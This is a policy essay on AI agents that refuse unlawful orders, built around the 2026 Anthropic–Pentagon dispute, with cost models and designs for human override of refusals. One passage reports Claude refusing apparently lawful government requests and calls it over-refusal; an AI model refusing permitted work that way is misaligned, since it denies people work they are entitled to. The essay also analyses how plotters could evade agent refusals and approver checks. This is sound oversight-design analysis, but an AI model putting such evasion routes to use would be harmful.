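In 2026 a dispute broke out over who decides what the US military may do with AI, though it began with a contract rather than an unlawful order. In January, according to the newsletter *When AI Vendors Say No*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, refused to give up its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

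Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. The Pentagon argued that commanders need to know a system will perform a lawful task when they call on it, and that a vendor's restrictions made this uncertain. Neither side asked for permission to break the law.

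When talks failed, Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI had an agreement in principle to take Anthropic's place. Hegseth made the formal determination four days after the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation, which no American company had received before, keeps Claude out of the Defense Department's systems and contractors' work for the department.

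Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin first blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction and then, in August, ruled the designation unlawful under a statute mostly about adversaries who might sabotage government systems. That ruling remains in effect. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under a broader statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block functions the department considered authorized and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).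 Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the meaning of "manipulate" in the statute.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company could promise safe products if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled by 20 November. Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, citing three earlier cases in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

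Anthropic's two limits differ from a law-following agent's refusals because they rule out some things that the law allows. For example, the Astral Codex Ten contributors say that US agencies may not deliberately collect Americans' communications in bulk, but may keep what they pick up "incidentally" while spying on foreigners and then search it for a particular person. A law-following agent would run that search if the legal conditions were met, but a contract against mass surveillance might forbid it. The contributors add that the department can change many of its own rules at any time, in which case a law-following agent would have to follow the new ones.

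Some lawful orders may be dangerous enough to justify limits beyond the law. Davidson describes a fully lawful order to connect a country's entire automated military to one terminal. An agent that checked only legality would comply, even though this would give total control to whoever held the terminal, including a thief.

But the democratic objection applies more strongly to the limits a company writes into its contracts than to a law-following mandate. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, calls such limits "reverse regulation", in which private firms dictate how public institutions may use a critical technology. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) praises Anthropic for resisting the government, yet argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets shouldn't depend on the moral fortitude of one chief executive. A legislature would enact a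 law-following mandate and could repeal it. The developer would still shape how the agent interprets the law, so the mandate answers only part of the objection.

Claude's refusals caused a separate complaint. According to *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative site PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Nothing in that description suggests that the requests were unlawful or fell under the two contractual limits. This looks more like ordinary over-refusal, and Anthropic responded by developing Claude Gov, a version for national security work.

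Like GSA's draft clause, an "any lawful use" clause leaves room for a law-following agent. It needs something like one, because permitting only lawful uses doesn't stop an official from ordering an unlawful one. In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) accept that it seems reasonable for governments rather than shareholders to set the legal standards, but they object that a government may signal that it doesn't intend to follow its own laws. A law-following agent would partly answer this objection, as long as the same government couldn't tell the agent what the law means.

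The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could make such an agent risky to sell. If a company's motives don't matter, the Pentagon might treat a model that refuses orders it classifies as unlawful much like one that follows its developer's own ethical rule. In both cases, the developer has built in a refusal to do a task that the department believes is authorized. A developer could reply that a contract for lawful uses never authorized the task, but the court gave considerable weight to the department's view of what is authorized. A statute requiring the refusal would put the developer in a much stronger position, unless it also let the department's lawyers decide which orders are lawful.

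## When does an override prevent more harm than it causes?

An override makes the agent carry out orders it had refused, both lawful and unlawful. Whether this prevents more harm than it causes depends on how many orders of each kind there are, and on how much harm comes from refusing a lawful order or carrying out an unlawful one. The model below is an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions, not estimates for any real government.

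### The rule

Suppose a share u of all orders is unlawful. The agent refuses a share s of the unlawful orders and a share f of the lawful ones. (The letter s stood for something else in the earlier calculation about false statements.) Carrying out an unlawful order costs H, and blocking a lawful one costs C. Without an override, the average loss per order is

u × (1 − s) × H + (1 − u) × f × C.

Now add an override that lets through a share aU of the refused unlawful orders and a share aL of the refused lawful ones. It adds u × s × aU × H in harm and saves (1 − u) × f × aL × C. The saving is larger if

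aL / aU > (u × s × H) / ((1 − u) × f × C).

The left side is the override's selectivity, or how much more readily it releases lawful orders than unlawful ones. The selectivity must exceed the right side, which is the harm that the agent's refusals prevent divided by the harm they cause.

An override that releases lawful and unlawful orders equally often has a selectivity of 1. It can therefore help only if the required ratio is below 1, that is, if the refusals were doing more harm than good. The required ratio also rises as the agent gets more accurate, because a more accurate agent refuses more of the unlawful orders and fewer of the lawful ones. An override that helps with a less accurate agent may therefore do harm once the developer improves the agent.

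This is a standard way to reason about alarms. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, also use misses, false alarms, their costs and the frequency of failures to decide whether a person or a machine should respond to a fault. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains why acceptable error rates differ between machines. A system that automatically steers a fighter jet away from the ground must hardly ever raise a false alarm, because each one interrupts the mission. A lift door can stop for no reason fairly often, because people can nearly always take the stairs. For a law-following agent, C similarly depends on whether an official has another way to get lawful work done.

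### Case A: everyday violations

A hypothetical agency gives its agents 1,000,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful. Most of the unlawful orders are small abuses, such as looking up a neighbour's file. The agents refuse 90% of the unlawful orders and 2% of the lawful ones. Refusing a lawful order causes 1 unit of harm, and carrying out an unlawful order causes 100 units.

Without an override, the agents carry out 10 unlawful orders, for a loss of 1,000, and block 19,998 lawful ones, which brings the total loss to about 21,000. Suppose officials can attest to the lawfulness of their own orders, and do so for 95% of the lawful orders that the agents refused and 50% of the unlawful ones, because some wrongdoers don't want to put their names to a lie. The agents then carry out 55 unlawful orders and block about 1,000 lawful ones, and the total loss falls to about 6,500. The override's selectivity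 is 1.9, well above the required ratio of 0.45.

But an agent that never refused would lose only 10,000 here, less than half as much as the law-following agent without an override. With these numbers, refusing without an override is worthwhile only if the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 0.9% of lawful orders. Robotics has a similar problem. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors that stop and reset a robot when they predict it will fail. One monitor caught 88% of failures, but acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1%, and the actual rate was 7.25%. On a second robot model, the threshold was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

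The result for Case A doesn't depend on wrongdoers being afraid to sign. If they attested to every unlawful order that the agents refused, the loss would be about 11,000, still well below the 21,000 without an override, although the agency would then do slightly better with agents that never refuse. The result depends most on the assumed 2% rate of wrongful refusals. Below about 0.47%, self-attestation does more harm than good. At 0.09%, Claude Opus 5's rate on harmless chat requests, the loss would be 1,900 without an override and 5,500 with one, though a law-following agent might wrongly refuse far more often. The result also reverses if an unlawful order does more than about 420 times as much harm as a blocked lawful one, or if unlawful orders are more than about four times as common as assumed.

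The most similar published proposal, Zhao and Johnson's *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (2010), uses a game-theoretic model to argue that employees should be able to raise their own access rights to company data, with audits and incentives to discourage misuse. According to *A Longer Leash*, the Tuck School of Business's account of this work, employees wouldn't need prior approval, and the firm would later penalize anyone who had abused the privilege. Strict rules often work worse in practice, because firms that find them unworkable tend to ignore them. One study of an investment bank found that between 50% and 90% of employees had more access than they should. But Zhao and Johnson warn against using their scheme for a firm's most sensitive information.

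Some evidence suggests that people can be selective about overriding a machine. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at a child-maltreatment hotline who used a computed risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the machine's recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. However, they were presumably trying to get the answer right, unlike someone who overrides a machine in order to misuse it.

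Officials may also become less selective over time. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts from various drug-safety systems, and attributes high override rates partly to alerts that are too frequent and of poor quality. In Case A, more than 99% of refusals are mistakes, which is worse than any of those systems if each override there marks a false alert. Officials would soon learn to expect refusals to be wrong. Yet a refused order is about 440 times as likely to be unlawful as an accepted one, so whoever signs ought to examine it much more closely. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) formalizes this point with a model in which a person who makes the best use of an automated classifier applies a different standard of evidence depending on the classifier's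 output.

### Case B: a seizure of power

Now suppose that only one of the million orders is unlawful, but it is the decisive step in a seizure of power and causes 1,000,000 units of harm. The agents still refuse the unlawful order with 90% probability and block 2% of the lawful ones.

Without an override, the expected loss is about 120,000, of which 100,000 comes from the 10% chance that the agent fails to refuse the plot. Under self-attestation, the plotter signs as readily as an honest official would, so the override lifts 95% of both mistaken and correct refusals. The plot's chance of getting past the agent rises to 95.5%, and the expected loss rises to about 956,000. The override reduces the expected loss from delays by 19,000 but increases the expected harm from the plot by 855,000.

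An outside approver who releases 90% of the lawful orders and 10% of the unlawful ones does much better, but not well enough:

| Rule | Loss in Case A | Expected loss in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never refuses | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Refusal, no override | 21,000 | 120,000 |
| Refusal, self-attestation | 6,500 | 956,000 |
| Refusal, one outside approver | 3,900 | 192,000 |

Case B requires a ratio of 45, and this approver's selectivity is only 9. An approver who releases 90% of lawful orders would have to release no more than 2% of unlawful ones to be worth having. In Case A, the outside approver has the lowest loss in the table, but that figure leaves out the approver's time. If each of the roughly 20,000 reviews adds more than about 0.13 to the loss, self-attestation is better.

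Self-attestation would be worthwhile in Case B only if the harm from a seizure of power were less than about 22,000, or if the agent wrongly refused at least 90% of lawful orders, and neither is believable. The single outside approver would be worthwhile if that harm were less than 200,000, or if the agent wrongly refused more than 10% of lawful orders, which is possible for a badly made agent.

Even a perfect override, which released every lawful order and no unlawful orders, would save only 20,000 in Case B. Raising the agent's chance of refusing the plot from 90% to 92% would save the same number. If a developer can do either, improving the agent is safer because nobody can misuse the improvement.

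### How many approvers are enough?

Governments often require more than one person to approve a dangerous action before taking it. O'Keefe and colleagues list "multiple independent veto points" among the tools the law already uses to prevent lawless government action. The model can show how much these approvers help.

Suppose each approver releases 97% of lawful orders and 30% of unlawful ones, a mediocre selectivity of about 3.2. Requiring two independent approvers to agree squares each rate, as in the two-level organizations of *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). With n approvers, the selectivity is (0.97 / 0.30)ⁿ, which grows exponentially.

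| Who must approve | Lawful orders released | Unlawful orders released | Selectivity | Expected loss in Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 97% | 30% | 3.2 | 371,000 |
| Three independent approvers, all agreeing | 91% | 2.7% | 34 | 126,000 |
| Four independent approvers, all agreeing | 89% | 0.8% | 109 | 110,000 |
| Four approvers who follow one superior | 97% | 30% | 3.2 | 371,000 |
| Any one of four independent approvers | nearly 100% | 76% | 1.3 | 784,000 |

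Three approvers fall just short of the required ratio of 45, and four exceed it. But if all four do whatever one superior tells them, the government's four signatures reflect only one decision.

The last row covers a plotter who can take the request to one approver after another until somebody says yes. The economics paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems* compares "polyarchies", in which any one unit can accept a project, with "hierarchies", in which every level must. Polyarchies accept more bad projects than hierarchies do, but reject fewer good ones. The wording of an override clause therefore matters a great deal. A clause that requires approval from "the general counsel, the inspector general or a deputy secretary" creates a polyarchy, and replacing "or" with "and" makes it a hierarchy.

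Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, developed the closest published model to this one. Their organization chooses between good and bad investment projects instead of lawful and unlawful orders. If an approver passes good projects with probability p₁ and bad ones with probability p₂, and β is the required ratio, a hierarchy does best with

n = ln(β × ln p₂ / ln p₁) / ln(p₁ / p₂)

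levels. Putting in the numbers from Case B gives about six levels. For Case A it gives two or three. A worse mix of projects calls for more levels, and a higher cost of evaluation for fewer (the two figures above leave that cost out).

The burden of reviewing orders could easily decide whether an override is worthwhile. Four approvers reviewing in sequence would carry out about 76,000 reviews of lawful orders to save 10,000 that would be blocked without an override. The approvers are worth having only if the burden of each review is less than about 0.14, or a seventh, of the harm from a blocked order. Reviewing in sequence also takes longer than reviewing at the same time, which would matter to a commander under fire.

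Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organization has the same goals and differs only in judgment. This fits a firm choosing investments better than a government in which the plotter may have appointed the approvers. If there is even a 1.2% chance that the plotter controls all four approvers, an override with four approvers is worse than no override. If the chance is 5%, no number of extra approvers helps, because at least 5% of plots always get through and the selectivity can never exceed 20. Beyond the first few signatures, making the approvers more independent helps far more than adding more of them.

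The agent's accuracy can also reverse this result. If the agent wrongly refused 0.09% of lawful orders instead of 2%, the required ratio would rise to 1,000, and an override would need six independent approvers. The override could then rescue at most 900 lawful orders, so a legislature might reasonably decide against having one.

### When plotters respond to the rules

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of unlawful orders. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls treating a rational opponent as part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". He argues that whether to carry an umbrella is a problem for decision theory, but whether to speed when the police may be patrolling is a game against a rational opponent. A would-be abuser will look at the override clause before deciding what to order, so the number of unlawful orders can depend on the clause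 itself.

In Case A, self-attestation loses its advantage if it tempts officials into giving about 364 unlawful orders instead of 100. In Case B, it would have an advantage only if the fear of signing prevented about seven in eight plots that would otherwise go ahead. That is hard to believe, for the reasons given earlier about heads of state. Leaving out the override may also deter plotters, since fewer will try something that the agents are 90% likely to refuse.

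Heavier penalties might also fail to reduce false attestations. In the simplest version of Tsebelis's game, the auditor checks just often enough to leave the official indifferent between attesting truthfully and falsely. The auditor therefore checks a share G/F of the time, where G is again the gain from a false attestation and F is the penalty. Doubling the penalty halves the number of checks and does not change the number of false attestations. This result seems too neat, and a statute could prevent it by fixing the audit rate. Bianco also objects, in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), that a one-off game is the wrong model because the players would meet repeatedly.

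Repeated requests also increase the risk from a panel of approvers. If the plotter can submit the same request three times and get three independent decisions, the chance of at least one approval from the panel of four rises from 0.8% to 2.4%. At that rate, the panel is worse than no override, even if honest officials can resubmit their requests too. A panel that remembers its earlier decisions would avoid most of this increase.

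A plotter who splits the plan into innocent-looking parts, as President Palmer might, lowers s. If the agent catches the plot only 20% of the time, the required ratio in Case B drops from 45 to 10, and an override with a single outside approver almost meets it. The override does less harm here only because the agent was already providing little protection. Approvers who saw only one part at a time would probably miss the plot too.

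### What if nobody knows the odds or the price?

Case B assumes that the million orders include a plot. If a plot is only possible, the required ratio shrinks in proportion to its probability. The single outside approver becomes worthwhile when that probability is below 20%, and even self-attestation does when it is below about 2%.

In practice, one clause may have to cover both cases, because a plotter can describe the decisive order as routine. Suppose the million orders include the 100 everyday violations and perhaps a plot. Self-attestation then reduces the total loss only if the chance of a plot is below about 1.7%, or one plot per 59 million orders. Nobody knows whether a government would meet that condition. Successful seizures of power are rare in established democracies, but that record comes from a time when they needed many people's help.

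The approvers' error rates are not much easier to establish. If a panel rejected all 150 coup orders in a simulation, the result would show only that, with 95% confidence, it wrongly approves fewer than about 2% of such orders. The simulation also may not include the pressure a real president could apply.

The harm assigned to a seizure of power is even more contentious. If a blocked lawful order costs $100 in delay, Case B puts that harm at $100 million, roughly the price of one fighter jet. Almost everyone would put it far higher. Four approvers stop being enough above about 2.4 million units, or $240 million. But a lower probability of a plot can offset a higher figure for the harm, because the rule uses only the product of the two. Somebody who thinks a plot is a thousand times less likely than Case B assumes, and a seizure of power a thousand times more harmful, gets the same answers.

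Some people will refuse to weigh these harms against each other because they think no number of late benefit payments is as bad as a dictatorship. Taken literally, this makes H infinite, so no override that ever releases an unlawful order is worth having. It also means that the agent should refuse every order with the slightest chance of helping a plot, which would shut the government down, and few people who hold this view would accept that.

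A legislature that doesn't want to assign a value to democracy could instead cap the chance that a plot gets past both the agent and the override, for example at 11%, and then choose whichever permitted rule blocks the least lawful work. With the numbers in Case B, refusal without an override lets the plot through 10% of the time. An override that requires four independent approvers raises this to 10.7%, which is within the cap, but requiring only three raises it to 12.4%, which exceeds it.

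## Which override designs keep most of the protection?

A legislature can make an override harder to abuse by limiting what officials may vouch for, excluding some acts altogether, choosing the approvers, imposing a delay, capping how much one signature can authorize, or requiring notice to an outsider. These measures guard against different dangers, and most do little to stop someone who controls the people running them.

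### Facts that somebody can check

The mildest override lets an official supply a missing fact and leaves the agent to apply the law. It is safest when the fact can be checked against evidence the official doesn't control. "She consented by telephone at 10:15 on 3 March" can be checked against the phone company's record of the call, and the citizen can deny it. "She is a threat to public order" doesn't meet this test, since it is hard to say what would prove it false. The agent can do some of the checking itself, for example by writing to the citizen to confirm her consent before it opens the mailbox.

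An override can let the agent act on an official's attestation and have it checked afterwards. This works well when an honest official knows something the agent doesn't, but it fails when the check comes too late. If an official attests that terrorists have taken the parliament, anyone can find out by the next morning whether that was true, but the troops will already be inside. An override clause should therefore let the agent act on an unchecked attestation only where it can stop or reverse the act if the attestation turns out to be false.

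Senator Slotkin's waiver for autonomous weapons depends partly on a fact of this kind, the weapon's error rate. The Senate text requires the secretary of defense to send Congress the test results supporting the claimed rate, in an unclassified notification that can have a classified annex. The waiver's other condition, "extraordinary circumstances", is close to a matter of opinion.

### Acts that no signature unlocks

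An override design can exclude acts for which an override has almost no honest use. No official needs emergency permission to kill an opposition candidate, alter vote totals or erase the record of earlier overrides. Excluding such acts blocks hardly any lawful work, and they include the most harmful acts an override could permit. The exclusion applies only to overrides, so the agent can still act where the law itself makes an exception. For example, an agent that never helps detain a legislator on an official's say-so could still help the police arrest one for bribery under a judge's warrant.

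Some AI developers already separate the limits that customers can change from the ones they can't. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets operators (the businesses and agencies that build on Claude) adjust many defaults. An operator can confine Claude to one subject, give it a persona or switch on behaviour that is normally off, if there is plausibly a legitimate reason. An operator can't make Claude deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, or help with clearly illegal acts against the users Claude serves. No instruction, even from Anthropic, can lift a short list of "hard constraints". One of them forbids helping anyone to seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic reasons that Claude should refuse as some people in its place would, which is close to the safety rationale.

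The hard constraints give narrower protection than a law-following mandate would. Anthropic intends them for flagrant cases and leaves less clear ones to Claude's judgment, where an operator's reasons count. For example, the constraint against helping someone seize control of society wouldn't cover a police chief who wants to read one critic's email. The constitution also covers only Claude models for general use, and Anthropic trains some specialized models that don't fully fit it.

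OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, ranks rules by who can change them. Developers and users can change defaults such as style and tone, but not the top-level rules or the rule that the model must comply with applicable law. Neither company's document gives a procedure for cases where an official formally attests that an act is lawful. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and the Aithos Foundation's tests showed that what models do can differ a lot from it.

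A statute can have the same two levels, as Slotkin's bill does by making only one of its bans waivable. Its ban on domestic monitoring has no waiver. Part of that ban is stricter and applies even with an individualized legal basis, so the department could not use AI solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects.

Such a list is hard to word. If it covers "threats to democracy", agents will refuse a lot of honest work, and if it names only specific acts, a plotter will describe the act as something else.

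### Approvers whom the principal can't dismiss

Other grave acts can require a second person's agreement, as launching nuclear weapons does. Two officers are on duty in each underground control centre for the US Air Force's Minuteman missiles. When a launch order arrives, both compare its codes with codes from a locked safe, and both must turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach. A crew in a second control centre normally has to do the same before a missile launches.

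No American crew has launched a nuclear missile without authorization, but the wider system of checks has had lapses. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several teams in turn had skipped a check that would have revealed the warheads, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. When many people share a check, each may assume somebody else has done it.

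The two launch officers check only whether the order is genuine, not whether it is lawful or wise, and the president needs nobody's consent to give it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. General John Hyten, who then led US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if a launch order was illegal, but that check depends on the general, and the two-person rule does not strengthen it.

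An override with this design would protect well against a rogue technician, a stolen password or someone impersonating an official. It would hardly restrain President Palmer, because the two signers would only confirm that she had given the order.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would require three officials to verify jointly that an autonomous weapon meets the bill's standards, before its formal development and again before its use. The officials are two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Department lawyers would also review the weapon. These reviews could catch many bad designs. But all three officials answer to the same president, so they might provide little more protection than one official would against a plot led by the president.

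The HALO Act also contains a sentence that reads like an override. A weapon's design must require "independent review and analysis of a designated commander" before the weapon does certain things, including "taking actions contravening applicable law". Read literally, this refers an unlawful act to the commander instead of forbidding it, and the bill doesn't specify what the weapon must do if the commander approves. Other clauses require compliance with the law, so the drafters probably didn't intend an override, but a designer who followed the wording closely could still build a responsibility override.

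There are few federal officials a US president cannot remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Federal judges, who can serve for life, and members of Congress are much harder to remove.

Under Senator Gillibrand's bill, according to her office, the department could field an autonomous weapon outside the bill's exceptions only after Congress enacted a joint resolution, and the permission would last three years. Congressional approval suits a decision about a type of weapon but is far too slow for a single order. The nearest practical equivalent for a single order is approval by a judge on call.

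### Acting first and answering to a court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 offers a way to involve a judge without delaying action in an emergency. The US government normally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected foreign agent in the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize the surveillance first if they reasonably determine that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. The attorney general must tell a judge of the court at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the court refuses, or no order arrives in time, the surveillance must stop. The government then generally can't use what it learned as evidence, and it can use information about Americans without their consent only if the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

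A law-following agent could apply this procedure more strictly than people do. It could notify the court itself, close the mailbox on the seventh day if no order had arrived, and block access to whatever it had copied.

FISA's record is mixed. Congress gave the attorney general 24 hours to apply, then extended the deadline to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. By March 2003, John Ashcroft had signed more than 170 emergency authorizations since the attacks of 11 September 2001, about three times as many as his predecessors had signed in the previous 23 years. Much of that increase may have been justified, but growth like this can make an exception routine.

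Between 1979 and 2012 the court denied about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications, most of which were not emergencies. Its presiding judge replied to critics in 2013 that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantively after the court asked questions. But the judges usually hear only the government's side. In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on a sample of 29 applications to watch Americans. The FBI could produce its supporting files for 25 of them, and he found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all 25, although the department later judged very few of the errors to be material.

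From October 2001, President George W. Bush also bypassed the procedure by authorizing the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls without asking the court. After the *New York Times* revealed this in 2005, the administration argued that even the emergency procedure was too slow. So a fairly generous override did not keep the executive within the rules.

FISA's method also depends on acts that somebody can stop and partly undo. A court that rules within a week can end access to a mailbox, but it cannot reverse the killing of Senator Stephens. Acting before the court rules is therefore reasonable for searches, and perhaps for freezing a bank account, but not for lethal force.

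### Delay and limits on quantity

A mandatory waiting period gives other people time to object and the official time to reconsider. Its value depends mostly on whether anyone outside the plan knows about the override. Suppose outsiders know and have a 5% chance of stopping an abuse each hour. A 24-hour wait would then stop about 71% of abuses, and a 72-hour wait more than 97%. If the override is secret and the hourly chance is 0.1%, the same waits would stop about 2% and 7%.

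Waiting hurts honest officials most in an emergency, but plotters could easily use an emergency exception to avoid the wait. A patient plotter can also get around it by signing three days early. Applying the wait only to the part of an act that does the damage would help. The agent could copy and seal the mailbox at once, so that nobody can destroy evidence, and then wait a day before letting an official read it.

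A cap on quantity guards against one signature releasing every copy of an agent. It has to count acts instead of agents, because one agent can open a thousand mailboxes. It also has to limit each official over a period of time, because signing 20 forms takes only a few minutes. If each official can release 50 searches a week, one official would need 20 weeks to complete 1,000 unlawful searches. If an auditor has a 10% chance of noticing in any given week, the official has only about a 12% chance of finishing unnoticed. Twenty officials could finish within a week, but then 20 people would know about the plan.

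The cap works against mass surveillance or a campaign of tax audits against political opponents. It doesn't prevent an abuse that needs only one act, such as steering one bus. It might also delay thousands of legitimate payments after an earthquake, so the limits would have to differ by type of act.

### Telling somebody outside

Notifying an outside body takes little effort and doesn't delay lawful work. Slotkin's bill would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress within five days of issuing a waiver, and again after any substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets. Gillibrand's bill would normally require 15 days' advance notice, but in extraordinary circumstances it would allow notice up to 48 hours after deployment.

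Notice within five days is soon enough for Congress to object to a waiver that lasts a year, but it is useless against a quick seizure of power such as President Yoon's martial law, which lasted about six hours. Gillibrand's advance notice requirement is better, but anyone planning a coup would use its exception for extraordinary circumstances.

These notices also come from the officials themselves, and an official who is breaking the law might not send one. An AI agent could send the notice before acting and treat the override as invalid until the recipient acknowledges the notice. A plotter would then have to cut off the recipient or forge the acknowledgement, which takes more work and perhaps more people.

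*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal posted on the Alignment Forum, details how a company could record its own overrides. Its author, who has left Google DeepMind, expected Google's cloud division to use any loophole to push deals through and the Pentagon to want no terms at all. A seven-member body would check government contracts against two standards, one requiring human control over the use of force and one forbidding AI profiling of people from bulk data. It would have ten business days for a review, with one possible extension, and could not block a contract. Only the Chief Scientist or the chief executive could override a finding of non-compliance, and whoever did so would have to give the body a written explanation within 30 days.

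A yearly report to the company's AI employees would give the number of these overrides and the rank of the person who made each one. If six of the seven members still disagreed after reading the explanation, the case would go to a committee of the company's board. For findings about the use of force, five members' disagreement would be enough.

Counting overrides should help limit the slow growth of exceptions, but it would help less against a single grave abuse, because an override of a small police contract would count the same as an override of a national surveillance system. The report would not be public, and the findings would stay confidential. The body would be less independent than a court, because the Chief Scientist would appoint its members and could remove them with a written explanation.

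The proposal partly makes up for this by letting employees ask whether their project went ahead despite a finding of non-compliance. If it did, the company could not require them to keep working on it. This brings back some of the people who might refuse, which a count of overrides alone would not do.

### What Congress has done with the bills

None of the three senators' bills has become law. The senators hoped to get their ideas into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Slotkin expected the Senate committee to include her text in its draft, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Gillibrand introduced her bill without co-sponsors and planned to offer parts of it as amendments, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

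The committee instead drew mostly on the bill from Senators Reed and Coons, along with substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft forbids AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons but omits Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting of them. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, although Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

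The draft would require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets and to let operators intervene or shut them down. Those features help a person stop a machine, but they offer no protection when the machine refuses to continue and the person wants it to go on, which is the problem with principal overrides.

The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July. The Senate has not taken up the committee's version since a procedural vote failed that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff were negotiating a compromise in November, and both versions will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed a final bill. Work would then start again under Democratic majorities, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still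 pushing to add chip export restrictions to the final bill.

### Is it a deployment or a coup?

A law could set different overrides for different orders: an official's own signature for a late notice, a judge's approval for a search, and no override for a coup. The agent would then have to classify an order before it knew whether an override counted. But a coup and a lawful deployment can begin with the same order, to move troops to the capital, and General Rennick would cite his legal memo to claim that his order was lawful.

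Putting an order in the wrong category can undo much of the protection. Suppose an agent refuses a plot 90% of the time. In 80% of those refusals, it recognizes the order as part of a coup. In the rest, it treats the order as an ordinary doubtful one, and the general's own signature overrides the refusal 95% of the time. The plot's chance of getting past the agent rises from 10% to about 27%. To keep that chance below 11%, the agent would have to put nearly 99% of the plots it refuses in the right category. It could do this by classifying more orders as grave, but that would leave a larger number of honest officials unable to override a mistaken refusal.

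Anthropic's bright lines cover only flagrant cases, which limits wrongful refusals. But a plotter with a good cover story can make a case look less flagrant, so the bright lines may not apply. A mandate could instead apply its strictest rule whenever the agent estimates a chance of, say, 5% or more that an order is part of a coup. Because coups are rare, nearly all the orders the rule caught would be lawful, so officials would tolerate it only if they could get orders confirmed quickly.

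Lawmakers could also define the strict category by things the agent can observe, so that it doesn't have to judge the general's purpose. For example, the rule could cover any armed unit entering a legislature, a court or a place where officials count votes. A useful provision in the HALO Act would limit each weapon's targets, area and time of operation, and the weapon could not widen those limits without explicit human authorization. A corps with permission to train in Texas would need new permission to go to Washington, so the agent would have a clear event to react to. But the bill lets the designated commander give that permission, and here that could be Rennick.

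A rule based on location would also apply to legitimate deployments. On 6 January 2021, the chief of the Capitol Police asked for National Guard troops at 1:49 p.m., as rioters were attacking the Capitol. The troops didn't reach the building until after 5 p.m. Slow approval left the legislature exposed that day, so whoever approves such orders needs to act quickly.

The best choice may be to require consent from the institution that the troops would enter. If the legislature's presiding officers or its own police chief had to consent, a president who wanted to stop a vote would need approval from the people he was trying to stop. This still isn't secure, because the presiding officers might support the plot or be hiding from gunmen with their phones off. The mandate would need a rule for what happens if nobody answers. If silence counts as consent, the plotter could cut the phone lines to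 get the troops in, and if it counts as refusal, attackers could cut them to keep troops from coming to help.

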